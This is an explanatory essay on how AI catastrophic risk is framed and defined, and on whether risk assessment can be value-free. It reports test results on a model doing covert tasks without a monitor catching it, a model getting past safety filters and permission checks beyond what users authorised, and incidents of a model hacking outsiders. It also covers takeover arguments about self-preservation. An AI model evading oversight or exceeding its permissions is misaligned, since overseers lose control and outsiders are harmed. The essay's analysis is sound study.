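# Catastrophic Risk from AI as a Technical, Ethical and Political Problem

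## What does it mean to call AI catastrophe a technical, ethical or political problem?

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI will cause harm on a global scale, such as the death of a large share of humanity. Company executives, academics and governments disagree about what sort of problem it is. Some see it as a technical problem, because nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a very capable AI system will do what its makers intend. Others see it as an ethical problem about what risks one group of people may take on behalf of everyone else. Still others see it as a political problem about who controls the technology and what drives them to build it so fast.

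On September 1, 2026, the AI company Anthropic released its most capable model up to then in two versions, Claude Fable 5.1 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the new model's tests and safeguards, rates the risk that misbehaviour by the company's models would cause a catastrophe as "low". The company had raised this rating in August from the "very low" it gave earlier in the year, after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, although it thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. Somebody had to decide whether a "low" risk was acceptable when deploying the stronger model.

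That person needs to know whether the model will behave as intended. Anthropic's evidence included a test in which a model tries to complete a covert task without a monitoring system catching it. Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time with its step-by-step reasoning switched off and 13.9% with it on. An older model, tested against an older monitor, succeeded 15% of the time either way. Anthropic concluded that the new model was not significantly better at undermining oversight. An outsider who disputed that conclusion would be arguing about tests and what they measure.

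Test results don't show how much risk is worth taking, or for what purpose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives the company's ratings for four kinds of threat, then states its belief that its continued work would "pass a societal cost-benefit test" because that work keeps it in a position to do various beneficial things. A reader could accept every rating and still reject that claim, for instance because they believe no company may impose even a small chance of global disaster on people who never agreed to it.

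It also matters who decides. Here the company did, under a policy it wrote, and most of the people who would bear the harm have no direct say. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report when a decision to go ahead rests partly on a comparison with other developers' risks. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company and elect part of its board. Since April 2026 Anthropic has also let the trust request outside reviews of these reports. Such reviews can have some effect. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, examined one section of the February report and expected Anthropic to amend the public version.

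### The terms of the debate

A *descriptive claim* is about how things are or will be, such as "This bridge can carry forty tonnes." A *normative claim* is about what is good, right, acceptable or legitimate, such as "No lorry over thirty tonnes should cross this bridge." Engineers can settle the first by measurement, but settling the second also requires some view of how much extra safety is worth a longer detour.

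People use the word "risk" on both sides of that line. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) separates four meanings: an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its consequences. The last is an *expected value*, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In Kasirzadeh's example, a chatbot gives wrong medical advice in 1% of consultations and the average liability claim is $500,000, so the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation. A patient might measure the harm differently and get a different figure from the same 1%. Expected value also explains why some people worry about disasters they think are very unlikely. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all eight billion people alive comes to eight million expected deaths.

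*Risk assessment* means estimating how likely and how severe a harm is, and *risk management* means deciding what to do about it, including how much of it to accept. For example, a hydrologist assesses flood risk by estimating that the chance of a flood is one in a hundred each year, and the town council manages that risk when it votes on whether to raise the levee. Regulators have often tried to give the two jobs to different people.

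Most writers start to classify the size of the harm with a grid from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Bostrom reserved the word "existential" for risks that are both global and terminal. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or another event that permanently destroys most of what the future could have held, though philosophers dispute the exact definition. An *existential risk* is the possibility of such a catastrophe, often expressed as a probability over a stated period, as in "one percent by 2100". *Catastrophic risk* is broader. An engineered virus that killed half of humanity would be a catastrophe by any definition, but an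 existential one only if the survivors could never recover. Even a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade is "endurable" on Bostrom's grid, though he added that he did not mean acceptable.

*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the intended goals or follow the intended values. Anthropic has already recorded small failures of alignment. In fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked, Mythos 5.1 got around safety filters or broken permission checks to finish a job that a user had given it. The user had not authorised it to do the job that way.

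A *framing* is a choice to treat something as a particular kind of problem, and it determines what counts as a cause, a solution and a relevant expert. For example, a city that blames road deaths on careless drivers will hire police officers and driving instructors. If it blames the design of its junctions, it will hire engineers, and if it blames its dependence on cars, it may build a tram.

### Three framings of AI catastrophe

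On the technical framing, catastrophe comes from a flaw in the system. Developers train a model whose goals differ from the ones they wanted, or whose behaviour they cannot predict or check. Bostrom described such a case in 2002, when he wrote that the creators of the first superintelligence might "make a mistake and give it goals that lead it to annihilate humankind". The remedies are better training, testing and monitoring, with containment for whatever the tests miss, and the relevant experts are machine-learning researchers and security engineers.

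On the ethical view, the problem lies in the choice to run the risk at all. Even when builders understand a machine well, it can be wrong to build it if they expose billions of people to danger for benefits that go mostly to themselves, or if they give no weight to people not yet born. The reasoning behind the choice is then at fault, and correcting it requires defensible principles about whose interests count and what people may ask others to bear. Moral philosophers are the obvious experts, though many of them would say that no expert can consent to a danger on other people's behalf.

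The political framing starts with the conditions AI developers work under: rival companies, rival states, impatient investors and regulators with little power. Writers who take this view use the term *structural risk* for harm that arises from the competition, incentives and institutions around a technology rather than from a single accident or misuse. Anthropic's risk assessments are a small example. The company separately assesses the risk its systems add to what other developers already impose ("marginal" risk) and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices ("absolute" risk). When several firms do the same dangerous thing, each can truthfully report that it adds little. GovAI notes that Anthropic can use the scheme to signal that the industry's risk is unacceptably high and still decide to proceed. Laws, treaties and a different distribution of power might change that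 incentive in a way that better tests would not, and they require the work of lawyers, political scientists and, on many accounts, the public.

The catastrophe itself may also take a political form. Kasirzadeh contrasts a "decisive" scenario, in which a superintelligent system causes disaster in one abrupt event, with an "accumulative" one, in which AI damages democratic institutions, markets and social trust over many years until a modest shock sets off a collapse from which civilisation does not recover. The accumulative scenario is a hypothesis about causes, so evidence can count for or against it. If it is right, a laboratory that looked only for a rogue machine would miss the gradual damage that leads to the collapse.

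### How the subject arose

Kasirzadeh traces the worry about AI catastrophe back to 1863, when the novelist Samuel Butler alluded to machines dominating humanity, and follows it through the mathematician Alan Turing to Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics. In 1960, Wiener warned against giving machines purposes that differ from our own. Around 2000, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky took up the worry in informal online essays.

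Bostrom's 2002 paper turned a scattered concern into a field with a definition and a catalogue of risks. AI had a modest place in the catalogue. Bostrom ranked the ways intelligent life could end in a sudden disaster very roughly by probability, and put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he restated the definition in terms of humanity's potential for "desirable future development". He also complained that the subject was neglected, citing a search of one academic database that found some 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction.

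His book *Superintelligence* (2014) made AI the central concern. Much of its case rests on two theses. The first is that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a highly intelligent system might have almost any goal. The second is that systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same means, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. Together they suggest that a system could destroy humanity without malice, while pursuing a goal as trivial as making paperclips. The argument is mostly about how such a machine would behave, and it drew many readers into technical work.

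Public attention came later. On May 30, 2023, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*. The signers of this single sentence wanted to make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among them. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted a succinct text to open up discussion. The signers made a normative claim, that the world should give this priority, but in so short a text they did not give a probability, a cause or a remedy, or say who should act. An engineer,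 a moral philosopher and a diplomat could therefore all sign with different problems in mind. Because some signers ran companies building the technology, critics soon questioned their motives.

By late 2026, companies and regulators routinely dealt with the question. Anthropic cites a Californian law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models among the rules that its risk assessments must satisfy. News outlets report changes in a company's risk rating. In August, Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described a model that Anthropic had no plans to release, though its staff already used it heavily for coding and other work. Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of this model than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests could no longer measure gains in ability. At the time, OpenAI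 was slowing the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out critical abilities in cyberattack. A company's caution can give a competitor the lead. An analyst told Axios that if Anthropic's rivals held back and Anthropic did not, it would probably be first to build AI on a par with human intelligence.

### Holding all three views

One person can accept all three framings. They can consistently think that misaligned goals are the likeliest mechanism of disaster, that exposing the public to that danger without its consent is wrong, and that commercial rivalry is the reason it happens anyway. Dan Hendrycks, the machine-learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety, comes close to accepting all three. In the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, he urged industry and governments to confront the threat to human existence while also addressing misinformation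 and malicious use, and he called for global action on the scale of past cooperation over nuclear weapons.

People disagree about which kind of problem should get the next research grant, law or month of delay, and about what each view omits. If engineers solved alignment tomorrow, and Anthropic could prove that its model would do exactly as told, someone would still have to choose whose instructions it followed. A dictator could use an obedient model as well as anyone. Suppose instead that a legitimate international body took over every decision about release. If its members read 22% for one model and 15% for another in a system card, they would need an engineer to explain what the difference meant. The engineer could not tell them how much danger the model's benefits were worth, so they would have to decide that themselves.

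## Can "existential catastrophe" be defined without a moral view?

A law that limited existential risk to one percent would have to define which events count. Human extinction can be defined without a moral view, since a biologist can tell whether a species has died out. But most people who study existential risk also worry about futures in which humans survive and things go terribly wrong. It is hard to say what those futures have in common without saying what makes a future good or bad.

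In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) surveys the possible definitions and tests each against awkward cases. Some of the cases are far-fetched, but they matter because anyone who reports a probability of existential catastrophe has taken a position, knowingly or not, on whether they count.

### Extinction

The simplest definition of an existential catastrophe is the extinction of the human species. Greaves finds two problems with it. First, it covers extinction at any time, while people fear early extinction. Humanity will die out whatever anyone does, because the universe will eventually run down, and if our descendants lasted as long as physics allows, their end would be no reason for alarm. Second, the definition puts too much weight on the species. *Homo sapiens* could go extinct without harm to anyone if humans evolved so far that biologists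 classed their descendants as a new species. Greaves extends this point to genetically altered humans and to machines that replace us, provided they have intelligence and a high degree of sentience (the capacity for experiences such as pleasure and pain), the two features she thinks make humans special.

Where people live doesn't matter to her either. People who settled other planets before Earth became uninhabitable would still have a future, while a thriving alien civilisation in another galaxy would do nothing to make up for our loss. She ends up with "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

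Greaves classes both extinction definitions as purely descriptive because they contain no moral terms. Two people with opposite moral views could apply her version and get the same answer, given a cut-off date in place of "premature" and a good theory of which beings are sentient. But moral reasoning guided her wording. She dropped "human species" because she thinks species membership is morally unimportant, and added "sentient" because she thinks sentience matters. Someone who thinks human survival matters for its own sake would have kept the first version.

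The bigger difficulty is that an extinction definition leaves out catastrophes that humanity survives. A nuclear war or a pandemic might leave a small population at subsistence level that never rebuilds advanced civilisation. An oppressive regime might use advanced technology to control the whole world permanently. Extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people Earth can support, without hastening extinction. Greaves wants the term to cover all of these. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), Cotton-Barratt and Ord of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute add a case in which the wrong event would count as the catastrophe under the extinction definition. A totalitarian regime uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion and rules for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. If only extinction counts, the catastrophe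 is the eruption, even though the regime had done most of the damage long before.

### Lost value and lost potential

The natural fix is to define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves takes the total value to be what the world would lose if humanity went painlessly extinct today. This covers the missing cases, but whether an event counts as a catastrophe then depends on what actually follows from it. Helping a stranger across the road slightly changes who meets whom and which children they have, and a century later a descendant of one of those children may set up a permanent tyranny. If so, the help was an existential catastrophe under this definition. Greaves finds that "arguably a little strange", though she doubts it would do any harm. Nobody could have predicted the tyranny, and refusing to help might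 just as easily have led to one.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord avoid the oddity by using expected value. For them, an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of *expected* value, and helping the stranger barely changes what anyone should expect. Greaves makes the idea precise. Call the expected value of the future, as the evidence now stands, N. Let C be its expected value on the supposition that the event happens, and X its expected value on the supposition that humanity goes painlessly extinct at once. The event is an existential catastrophe if

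N − C > α(N − X)

where α is a large fraction. The left side is what the event costs in expectation, and the bracket on the right is everything there is to lose. Greaves says one might take α to be 90%, but that 50% would also be reasonable.

When Greaves supposes that an event happens, she asks what it would cause. Imagine that a dictatorship takes over the world, that AI makes it impossible to dislodge, and that only the inner circle knows this. Everyone else remains hopeful. If they later learn the truth, they will expect a much worse future, but the discovery itself makes nothing worse. Greaves's version therefore counts the takeover as the catastrophe and the discovery only as evidence of it.

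Bostrom and Ord appeal to *potential* instead. Bostrom's 2013 definition covers the early extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, and also any drastic and lasting loss of its "potential for desirable future development". *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) defines existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves considers whether potential could mean the value of the best future that remains possible, and gives a counterexample. A totalitarian regime takes over the world and will very probably last until humans die out, but there is about a 1% chance that someone will overthrow it. The best future is still possible, so potential in this sense has fallen little, if at all. Yet a takeover like this is just the kind of event that people introduced the term "existential catastrophe" to cover.

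Suppose a free future is worth 100, life under the regime is worth 2, and extinction is worth 0. Before the takeover, while the regime is a remote prospect, expected value is close to 100. Afterwards it is 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 100, or about 3. The takeover has removed about 97% of the expected value, which is enough even if α is 90%.

"Potential" might instead mean what we should expect if humanity followed the best possible course from now on. Greaves rejects this too, because many of the feared scenarios are bad because humanity would not follow that course. She concludes that "potential", properly understood, means the same as expected value, and she would prefer that people use the plainer term.

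Every definition that goes beyond extinction in this way relies on a moral view that it does not itself supply. Cotton-Barratt and Ord acknowledge this. They write that "value" is "whatever it is we care about and want in the world", and they point out that "desirable" plays the same role in Bostrom's definition.

### Attempts to stay descriptive

Greaves reports that Cotton-Barratt and Ord both saw possible advantages in a purely descriptive definition. One might be that people in scientific settings that discourage evaluative language would be more willing to consider the subject if the term were neutral. Greaves is unconvinced. She suggests that researchers can use the evaluative concept to decide which events to study, then analyse one of them, such as an AI-enabled dictatorship, in less loaded terms. A descriptive definition wouldn't end the moral dispute either. People who use an evaluative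 definition agree that existential catastrophes are terrible but argue over which events qualify. With a descriptive definition, they would agree on which events qualify and argue over how bad those events are. Greaves sees no clear reason to prefer one argument to the other.

Greaves thinks a descriptive condition can usefully narrow an evaluative definition. Suppose a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, tortures them all and dies, and life is back to normal by 2200. With enough victims, the event would reduce expected value as much as extinction would. Since nobody seriously fears a short disaster of that kind, she adds the requirement that the loss be permanent. Narrowing a definition this way relies on beliefs about which bad things are likely and important, and someone with different beliefs may think the new definition excludes things it should include.

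Researchers on global disasters have also tried thresholds that anyone could check. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, mentions two for a "global catastrophe". One is 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, and the other is the loss of 10% of the world's population, about 800 million people. People with very different values could agree on whether either threshold had been met, but counting deaths can't settle which of these widely separated thresholds to use. *The existential risk space of climate change* more ambitiously defines existential risks as threats to the existence of a person, a community, a nation or humanity. It recognises two levels of severity, threats to survival and threats to basic human needs, and excludes well-being. This definition goes beyond extinction without requiring a full theory of the good future, but it might not cover a tyranny in which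 everyone was fed and housed but lived in terror.

### One set of forecasts, three levels of risk

Suppose forecasters agree on the chances of five futures, at most one of which can happen. The figures are invented. The last three columns show whether each future counts as an existential catastrophe under each of three definitions.

| Future | Chance | End of *Homo sapiens* | End of intelligent sentient life | Failure to reach a good technological maturity |
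|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painless extinction, with no successors | 2% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Permanent world dictatorship | 3% | No | No | Yes |
| Lasting, contented society without advanced technology | 5% | No | No | Yes |
| Flourishing sentient machines replace humans | 4% | Yes | No | No |
| Disaster followed by full recovery | 6% | No | No | No |
| **Existential risk** | | **6%** | **2%** | **10%** |

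The last column follows Bostrom's 2013 paper. He uses "technological maturity" to mean, roughly, the point at which a civilisation has come close to the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. On his account, a civilisation suffers an existential catastrophe if it never reaches that point or reaches it in a dismally flawed form. The contented society therefore counts as an existential catastrophe, as extinction does, even if everyone in it enjoys life and wants nothing more. The machine scenario doesn't, because the machines are Earth-originating intelligent life and their future is going well.

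Three analysts could accept every forecast in the table and report risks of 6%, 2% and 10%. A fourth, who shared Bostrom's view of the dictatorship but thought a contented life without advanced technology was good enough, would report 5%. Further research on dictatorships or machine minds might change the forecasts, but it wouldn't resolve the analysts' disagreement. If the law capped the risk at 5%, only the second and fourth analysts would say the risk was within the limit.

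Published estimates have the same ambiguity. *Extinction of the human species* notes that Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at about one in six. His estimate is for the destruction of humanity's potential, so it includes some futures in which people survive. Reading it as the chance that everyone dies overstates his claim.

### How severe is severe enough?

In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard. They took a "very broad view" of existential risk, which covered human extinction, the collapse of civilisation and any major catastrophe that people commonly associate with these. They warned that the studies dealt with different severities, and that some did not specify one.

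Seth Baum, executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), replied that nobody can estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe separately from its severity. His summary, GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, reads Beard and colleagues as putting the minimum severity at the collapse of civilisation, and notes that other studies put it elsewhere, for instance at extinction. Wherever the line falls, Baum splits the probability in two:

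probability of existential catastrophe = P₁ × P₂

P₁ is the chance that the initial event happens, and P₂ is the chance that, if it does, the harm reaches the minimum. If the minimum is the collapse of civilisation, and a nuclear war this century has a 10% chance of happening and a 30% chance of causing that collapse if it does, the existential risk from nuclear war is 3%. If the minimum is extinction, P₂ might be only 1%, and the risk falls to 0.1% even though the chance of war is the same. Baum complained that most of the studies in the review had not estimated P₂. They gave the chance of a war or an eruption without working out what would happen to the survivors, so they hadn't measured existential risk as Beard and colleagues defined it.

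Beard, Rowe and Fox welcomed most of this, but their reply, *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), raised a concern that terms like "existential catastrophe" can be both normative and non-normative. "There is a 2% chance of existential catastrophe" can be a forecast, but it can also mean that someone must act.

Their concern applies to Baum's P₂. The chance that a war kills nine people in ten is a factual matter, even if it is hard to estimate. The chance that the harm is *severe enough* also depends on how very different outcomes are ranked by severity. Someone who would rather humanity ended painlessly than lived forever under a tyrant ranks the tyranny as more severe than extinction, while someone with the opposite preference ranks it as less severe. If both set the minimum at extinction, the tyranny qualifies only for the first person. Baum's formula is correct for both of them, but they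 will put different numbers into it.

### Moral views on which extinction is not enormously bad

Greaves's broader definitions count an event as an existential catastrophe if it is about as bad as premature extinction, or worse. She acknowledges that this works only if premature extinction is enormously bad, and that this claim is controversial.

Much of the controversy is about population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people exist. According to total utilitarianism, the best outcome has the greatest sum of well-being, counting everyone who ever lives. On this view, if humanity dies out next year and trillions of happy people therefore never live, nearly all of the loss is the well-being they would have had. Philosophers who take a "person-affecting" approach think that how bad an outcome is depends on whether it is bad for somebody. People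 who never exist don't miss anything, so on the simplest such view a painless extinction is bad because of what the people alive now would lose. That loss is very great, but it is a small part of what a total utilitarian would count. Greaves says only that the implications of person-affecting views for extinction are "less clear", since these views come in many versions.

Other philosophers give strong priority to reducing suffering. A long future would probably contain dreadful lives as well as happy ones, and if the dreadful ones count for much more, an early end may be no loss. On a typical asymmetric view, creating a miserable life is bad, but creating a happy one is not good to the same degree. *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term* (Rozendal, 2019) concludes that the expected value of reducing extinction risk depends partly on how a person divides their confidence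 between totalism and asymmetric views.

Some writers also start from the total utilitarian's sum of welfare and argue that humans do so much harm to other species that the world would be better off without us. Whether they are right depends partly on facts, such as how much farmed and wild animals suffer and how long people will go on farming animals.

A person can reject total utilitarianism and still think extinction would be enormously bad. Greaves cites philosophers who explore that idea on quite different grounds, including one who draws on Thomas Aquinas, so the benchmark has wider support than any one theory of population ethics. It still fails for people who think extinction is no great loss, because "as bad as extinction" might then include quite mild misfortunes. If they care mainly about suffering, they may remove the painless extinction from the table, keep the dictatorship and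 report an existential risk of 3%. Greaves doesn't settle which benchmark they should use, but for those who hold this view because of the harm humans do to animals, she suggests counting only the value of human lives. In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp conclude more radically that any definition by loss of value is objectionable because it ties the field to a particular group's value system.

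### Agreement on the worst cases

The choice of definition may not matter much in practice. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that the definitions agree most of the time, and they recommend the plainer phrase "extinction risk" wherever it will do. Greaves expects that even people who think extinction is no great loss would count some of her other cases, such as a totalitarian takeover of the world, as existential catastrophes. This much agreement is enough for some decisions. If an AI system killed everyone, eight billion people would die against their will, and hardly any moral view treats that as tolerable. An engineer can work to prevent it without settling population ethics.

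The agreement is less useful when there are many middling futures. Bostrom himself wrote that the concept of existential risk works best if likely scenarios divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues at length that they don't. A permanent dictator, for example, might produce anything from the worst possible society to the best, depending on what the dictator wanted.

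The same paper describes a case in which everyone could agree about extinction and still choose badly. In it, small terrorist groups have acquired weapons that could kill everyone on Earth, and the risk that this happens within the century is 1%. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, lowering the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times. If the future is otherwise worth 100, its expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. Anyone who looks only at existential risk will choose the government and lose four points of expected value. Defending that choice by calling the 5% loss trivial would also require a judgement about value.

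Policies can also make some of the futures that people disagree about more likely and others less likely. Suppose that a permanent worldwide ban on advanced AI would cut the chance that machines replace humans from 4% to 1%, raise the chance of a lasting society without advanced technology from 5% to 8%, and leave the other three chances unchanged. Existential risk would then fall from 6% to 3% if it means the end of *Homo sapiens*, rise from 10% to 13% by Bostrom's standard, and stay at 2% if it means the end of intelligent sentient life. Three advisers who agreed on every forecast and all dreaded tyranny and mass death could still give a minister three different answers about whether the ban would reduce existential risk.

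## Can the risk be assessed without value judgements?

The minister's three advisers disagreed about what counts as an existential catastrophe but shared the same forecasts. On a popular view, making such forecasts is part of risk assessment, and values come in only later, with risk management. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists can keep values out of their assessments. Their argument is about *inductive risk*, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence, where errors cause practical harm.

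### How sure is sure enough?

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the argument its best-known form in six pages. ("Qua" means "in the role of".) He set aside the familiar points that scientists choose their topics and have prejudices like anyone else. A defender of value-free science can admit both, because choosing a topic comes before the research and a good scientist tries to keep prejudice out of it. Rudner wanted to show that even a perfect scientist would make value judgements in the course of the work itself. His argument goes like this:

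1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how serious, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists, as scientists, make value judgements.

We would want to be much surer before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a poison than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner also wondered how probable the Manhattan Project's physicists needed it to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that probability was high enough.

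The philosopher Carl Hempel later introduced the term "inductive risk". He pointed out that applying a rule for accepting hypotheses has four possible outcomes, since the scientist may accept or reject a hypothesis that is true or false. Nobody can judge whether the rule is good without assigning a value to each outcome.

Elementary decision theory turns this into a formula. Suppose a reviewer must either call an AI system safe, in which case the company releases it, or refuse, in which case the company holds it back. Let p be the probability that release would cause a catastrophe. Let L be the cost of wrongly releasing the system and D the cost of wrongly holding it back, and say that the two correct decisions cost nothing. Releasing the system has an expected cost of pL, and holding it has an expected cost of (1 − p)D. To keep the expected cost down, the reviewer should call the system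 safe only if pL is less than (1 − p)D, which comes to

p < D/(D + L)

If the estimated probability of catastrophe, p, is 0.001 and the harm of a needless delay, D, is 1, the decision depends on L, the harm of a catastrophe. A reviewer who thinks a catastrophe is 100 times as bad as a needless delay sets L at 100. The threshold is then 1/101, or about 0.0099, and the company releases the system because p is below it. If the reviewer sets L at 10,000, the threshold falls to about 0.0001 and the company holds the system back. The evidence and the estimate of p are the same in both cases, but the decision changes once L exceeds 999.

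Anyone who thinks that no company may impose such a risk would reject the formula. This view is also a value judgement, and it would also affect what the reviewer calls "safe".

### Values in the method and the data

Rudner focused mainly on when a scientist accepts a conclusion. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, found the same problem much earlier in the process. Her example is research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer in laboratory rats.

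Some rats get cancer whether or not they have had any dioxin, so toxicologists must decide how big a difference between the dosed and undosed animals counts as real. A strict standard of statistical significance raises fewer false alarms but misses more real effects, and a lax one does the reverse. A larger study would reduce both errors, but a two-year study of 200 rats already cost about $3 million. False alarms lead to needless regulation, which costs industry money, and missed effects lead to weak regulation, which harms public health. Most researchers use the significance level customary in their field, but Douglas argues that anyone who chose a level deliberately would have to weigh those two harms.

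Someone then has to interpret the data. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of dioxin in rats that became central to regulation. The original team found liver tumours in 20 of the 50 female rats on the middle dose. A pathologist working for the US Environmental Protection Agency examined the same liver slides in 1980 and found tumours in 27. In 1990 seven pathologists, assembled by a contractor at the paper industry's request, found them in 9. The seven couldn't agree on how to classify what they saw, so they decided by majority vote. Maine relaxed its regulations after that re-evaluation.

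The usual protection against bias is to hide from the pathologist which animals received the chemical. This didn't fully work here, because the higher doses left other damage visible under the microscope. Anyone who classed the doubtful cases as harmless therefore knew that this would make dioxin look safer.

Interpreting the results raises the problem again. Many toxicologists assume that every poison has a dose below which it does nothing. But radiation can cause cancer at any dose, and dioxin might too. If scientists wrongly assume a safe dose, the public gets too little protection, and if they wrongly deny one, industry bears needless costs.

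Douglas thinks the role of values in science should be limited. They should not affect a scientist's judgement of whether a piece of evidence supports a hypothesis. A pathologist who sees a tumour because she wants to see one is doing bad science. Values play an indirect role when a scientist who might be wrong either way has to decide which mistake to guard against more.

People who assess AI systems make similar choices. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not significantly better than an older model at getting a covert task past a monitor. Requiring a significant difference protects against false alarms, but someone more worried about missed danger would ask how large an improvement the test could have overlooked. Assessors also have to classify ambiguous evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses complaints about the company from the AI safety advocate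 Nathan Calvin. One is that Anthropic wrote to Congress about incidents in which its model had hacked outsiders, blamed the incidents on a misconfiguration rather than on misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back. Which of the two causes an assessor assigns to such an incident changes how dangerous the model looks.

AI raises a question similar to that of a safe dose, which is whether the relevant abilities and tendencies change smoothly or suddenly with scale. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists the possibility of sudden change as a limitation. An assessor who expects smooth change can take much more reassurance from the behaviour of earlier, weaker models than one who expects jumps.

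### Can scientists just report the probability?

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A laboratory injecting mice needs less assurance than a clinic injecting children, but the scientist who tests the batch can report the probability and let each user apply their own standard. An AI reviewer could likewise report that p = 0.001 and leave others to decide whether L is 100 or 10,000.

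Rudner had anticipated this, writing that to state that the probability is p is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is p. The scientist must then still decide whether the evidence for that hypothesis is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that giving a probability to a hypothesis is different from accepting a second hypothesis about the probability. Someone who offers odds on a horse, for example, isn't committed to a theory of the odds. Douglas later argued that Jeffrey's answer leads to a regress, in which each probability needs another probability to support it until the scientist finally accepts one.

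Isaac Levi raised a different objection. He distinguished believing a hypothesis from acting on it, and thought that only action requires a view about practical consequences. In his view, a scientist who seeks only the truth can follow shared standards of inference, such as simplicity and explanatory power, and suspend judgement when the evidence falls short. Douglas, in *Values in Science*, replies that scientists have authority and people act on what they say. A scientist who announces a finding without considering what will happen if it is wrong may be reckless or negligent, as anyone else may be. This is a good reason to be careful about announcements, but it doesn't show that Levi was wrong about belief, since a scientist could believe a finding and still be cautious about when to announce it.

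Gregor Betz replied in 2013 that scientists can hedge a claim until the evidence establishes it. A toxicologist who can't tell whether dioxin has a safe dose can report what follows in each case. Hardly anyone could dispute the hedged statement, so there is little risk of error left that would call for value judgements. According to Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, Betz also thinks science needs the value-free ideal for its political legitimacy, because it is a problem if the values of unelected scientists settle public questions.

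Another of the critics they cite, Henschen, argued in 2021 that nobody had refuted Jeffrey or Levi. He doesn't claim that either was right, and points out that they can't both be, since Levi's scientist decides what to believe and Jeffrey's only assigns probabilities. He also argues that the regress soon stops in an ordinary experiment. The probability that dioxin is harmless depends on some statistical assumptions, which researchers can check, and on how the slides are read. Researchers can bound the error in reading the slides by counting all the doubtful cases as tumours and then counting none of them.

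He also suggests that scientists who must accept a hypothesis should do so conditionally. Seismologists who see a 5% chance of a major earthquake should tell residents to leave if being at home in an earthquake would be at least 20 times as bad as a needless evacuation. They shouldn't sound the all-clear. This is roughly the threshold formula, with the residents choosing the value of L.

Both sides cite the discovery of the Higgs boson as support for their view. Physicists demanded a result that chance alone would produce about once in 3.5 million tries. Henschen thinks they had technical reasons for such a strict standard, among them that a false discovery would misdirect later research. Douglas thinks particle physicists can be this strict because the public loses very little if they wait. They agree that the consequences of error mattered, but disagree partly about whether harm to future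 research counts as a "value" in the relevant sense.

Uygun Tunç and Tunç are more hostile to Rudner's conclusion. They think his argument shows only that science is fallible, which everyone already knew, and that bringing in social values does not strengthen weak evidence. It could also make agreement harder, because more evidence tends to resolve scientific disputes but may not resolve disputes about values.

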